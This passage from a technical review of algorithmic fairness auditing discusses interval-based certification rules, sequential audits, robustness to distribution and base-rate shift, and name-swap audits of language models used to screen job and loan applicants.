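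The rule for issuing a certificate is weak because a model passes if the interval for the TPR gap includes zero, and small samples give wide intervals. If the true gap is five points, a model tested on 200 positives in each group would pass about four times in five, but with 4,000 in each group it would almost never pass. A company could therefore improve its chance of getting a certificate by supplying less data.

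The result of their own COMPAS audit depends on the width of the interval. They found PPV was between 1.8 and 5.8 points higher for black defendants than for white ones, so COMPAS failed. But that interval is about as narrow as it would be if they knew the PPV for white defendants exactly, and that PPV is an estimate from 854 people. Calculated from ProPublica's counts with sampling error in both groups, the interval runs from just below zero to 7.7 points, and COMPAS would narrowly have earned a certificate of fairness.

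A safer rule would be to certify a model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. With 200 positives in each group, no model could pass at a tolerance of five points. Tang and colleagues use one-sided tests to flag groups with large gaps, and an auditor could use the same tests to apply this rule.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues set a tolerance of five points. After each query, they compare how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it. The model fails once a gap above the tolerance fits 16 times better, and passes once a gap within it fits 4.75 times better, so a pass takes less evidence than a failure. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the pool runs out, the audit ends without a verdict. They took the limits of 16 and 4.75 from a simpler kind of test and don't claim that these guarantee particular error rates.

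Larger gaps took fewer queries to detect. On Adult, the older census data, selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points, and about 200 queries were enough. On Californian income data, the gap was 9 points, and the audit used about 2,400 queries but still reached no verdict in 25 to 30 per cent of runs. The equal opportunity audits on Adult did worst because the gaps were about 8 points, close to the tolerance. Measuring all 3,362 positives in the pool always gave the right verdict, but those same records defined the right verdict.

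The choice of criterion matters a great deal. One of their models, trained on Adult to satisfy demographic parity, had selection rates that differed by only 0.4 points between groups, but its TPRs differed by 32 points.

Ehyaei and colleagues ask whether a gap would stay small if the population changed. They look for the largest gap that could result from moving people's features by a limited distance. In the simplest version, nobody can move by more than δ. The largest TPR gap in favour of one group is then the measured gap, plus the share of that group's positives whom the model refuses by less than δ, plus the share of the other group's positives whom it selects by less than δ. If the measured gap is zero and these shares are 4 and 3 per cent, the gap could grow to 7 percentage points.

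The calculation keeps everyone's group and outcome fixed, so its guarantee does not cover a change in base rates. This limitation matters less for equalised odds. In the simplest version, the worst case depends only on people's features within each group and outcome, so the same bound would apply at any base rates.

Choosing δ is harder, since nobody can say in advance how far next year's applicants will differ from this year's. In their main test, Ehyaei and colleagues trained models on samples of 1,000 home-equity applications and compared each worst-case estimate with the gap in the full data set. The samples and the full data came from the same population, so the result is evidence of protection against sampling error, not against real change, and doesn't help in choosing δ. Their proofs also require a fixed decision for each person, which excludes randomised thresholds.

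Ajarra and Basu keep the population fixed and let the model change. The company gives the auditor a sample of the old model's decisions and describes the kinds of model it might use next. The auditor estimates the old model's selection rate gap and looks for new models that would preserve it. In their tests, a neural network or a collection of decision trees replaced a simple statistical model. They say their errors stayed below a tolerance of half a point, but the table shows the larger errors from their own summary of the results with 1,000 records.

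An update can pass this audit by leaving an unfair gap unchanged. It can also keep the selection rates the same but select different people, which could change the TPR and FPR in every group. A lender that relies on equalised odds would therefore need to remeasure its error rates after each update.

### Checking a new population without outcomes

A lender that keeps its rule can rely on old error rates if only the base rates have changed. It can partly check this before it knows who will repay. Under a pure base-rate shift, each group's new scores must be a mixture of the scores that its positives and negatives had before. For any range of scores,

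new share of the group = π_new × old share of positives + (1 − π_new) × old share of negatives.

The lender doesn't know the new base rate, but the same value has to fit every range of scores. Suppose group B's scores fall into three bands and the lender selects everyone in the top two.

| Group B | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old positives | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Old negatives | 10% | 20% | 70% |
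| New applicants, pure shift to a base rate of 40% | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| New applicants, first alternative | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| New applicants, second alternative | 19% | 23% | 58% |

The third and fourth rows have the same selection rate, 46 per cent, so a lender that looked only at selection rates would estimate a base rate of 40 per cent for both. But in the fourth row, the high band implies a base rate of 20 per cent and the middle band implies 100 per cent. No single base rate fits both bands, so something else must have changed. If the lender had 200 new applicants and knew the old shares exactly, chance alone would produce such a poor fit less than one time in fifty.

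The last row fits a base rate of 30 per cent perfectly, but the true rate was 40 per cent. The row comes from the earlier hospital example with milder cases. If the mild cases' scores fall halfway between those of the old positives and the old negatives, the group looks like a mixture with fewer positives. The check then passes even though B's TPR has fallen from 70 to 60 per cent. An auditor can therefore use the check to refute the assumption of a pure base-rate shift, but not to prove it.

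Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) published a test of this kind in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, and knew of no other at the time. It checks a weaker condition than a pure base-rate shift, requiring only that the score keep the same distribution among positives and among negatives. That is enough for a lender whose decisions depend only on score and group. They also prove that the precision of any estimate of the new base rate is limited by the smaller of two samples, the old one with outcomes and the new one without, so even a million new applicants can't make up for having only a few hundred old records.

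Most methods in this field assume the condition instead of testing it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) assumes that only the base rates have changed and estimates the new ones from a classifier's predictions. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) presents an estimator designed to work even when the new data aren't an exact mixture. This helps in finding the base rate but doesn't show whether the old error rates still hold. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the pure shift as a boundary case in its theory, "not an empirical claim".

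*Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) tests the assumption on medical survival data and reports a p-value of 0.104. If the assumption were true, chance would produce at least as large a departure about one time in ten. The paper treats this as support for the assumption, but the support is weak for the same reason that a small audit with a wide interval is weak evidence of fairness. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a way to test a correction for base-rate shift without fixing the sample size in advance, which would suit a lender whose evidence arrives gradually.

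The lender still needs outcomes for some new applicants to find out whether error rates have stayed the same. But the mixture check can show early on that the lender should suspend the old certificate without waiting for those outcomes.

### Language models as deciders

All these methods assume that a given score means the same thing from one day to the next. Some employers now use large language models, which can read a CV and recommend a candidate without training on that employer's past hires. Auditors often test these models as economists have long tested human employers, by submitting matched CVs with names that suggest different races or sexes.

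Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such an audit on 14 models released over three years, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. They found that both racial and gender bias had reversed direction between generations of models. An auditor can invent as many applicants as the budget allows, and a sample of this size can measure a gap in selection rates to within about a percentage point.

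Invented applicants have no outcomes, however, so the audit can't produce a TPR or an FPR. It tests whether changing the name changes the model's output. In the example of groups E and F, a score based on the language spoken at home and one based on wealth would both pass, because neither uses the name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) addresses the separate question of validity, which any comparison of error rates depends on. Courts may soon want evidence of both kinds. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

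The evidence so far suggests that a language model's scores aren't stable enough to keep the same thresholds when its version or instructions change. Even if the law allowed an employer to adjust its cut-offs to offset an older model's bias, keeping that correction would widen the gap if a newer model were biased the other way. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, suggests that the direction of the bias may also depend on how the employer frames the task and words the advert. It reports that many earlier audits found higher scores for women, while another found that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts when it screened candidates.

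A candidate's result may depend on the other candidates. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), which studies identity cues on matched CVs, cites work on how irrelevant alternatives bias these models' hiring decisions. If adding a third CV changes which of two others the model prefers, no candidate has an independent score to which an employer could apply a threshold.

The problem is more manageable once the version, instructions and settings are fixed. A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same CV is then a randomised classifier, and an employer could score each candidate by the share of repeated runs that recommend them. Audits that compare average results for different names don't establish how much that share varies. The recent work is also mostly about hiring, including *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which audits whether such systems are ready for use. A bank that wants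 a language model to judge loan applications therefore has less evidence to draw on. It would have to run each application many times, compare the results with real repayments in every group, and start again whenever the supplier changed the model.
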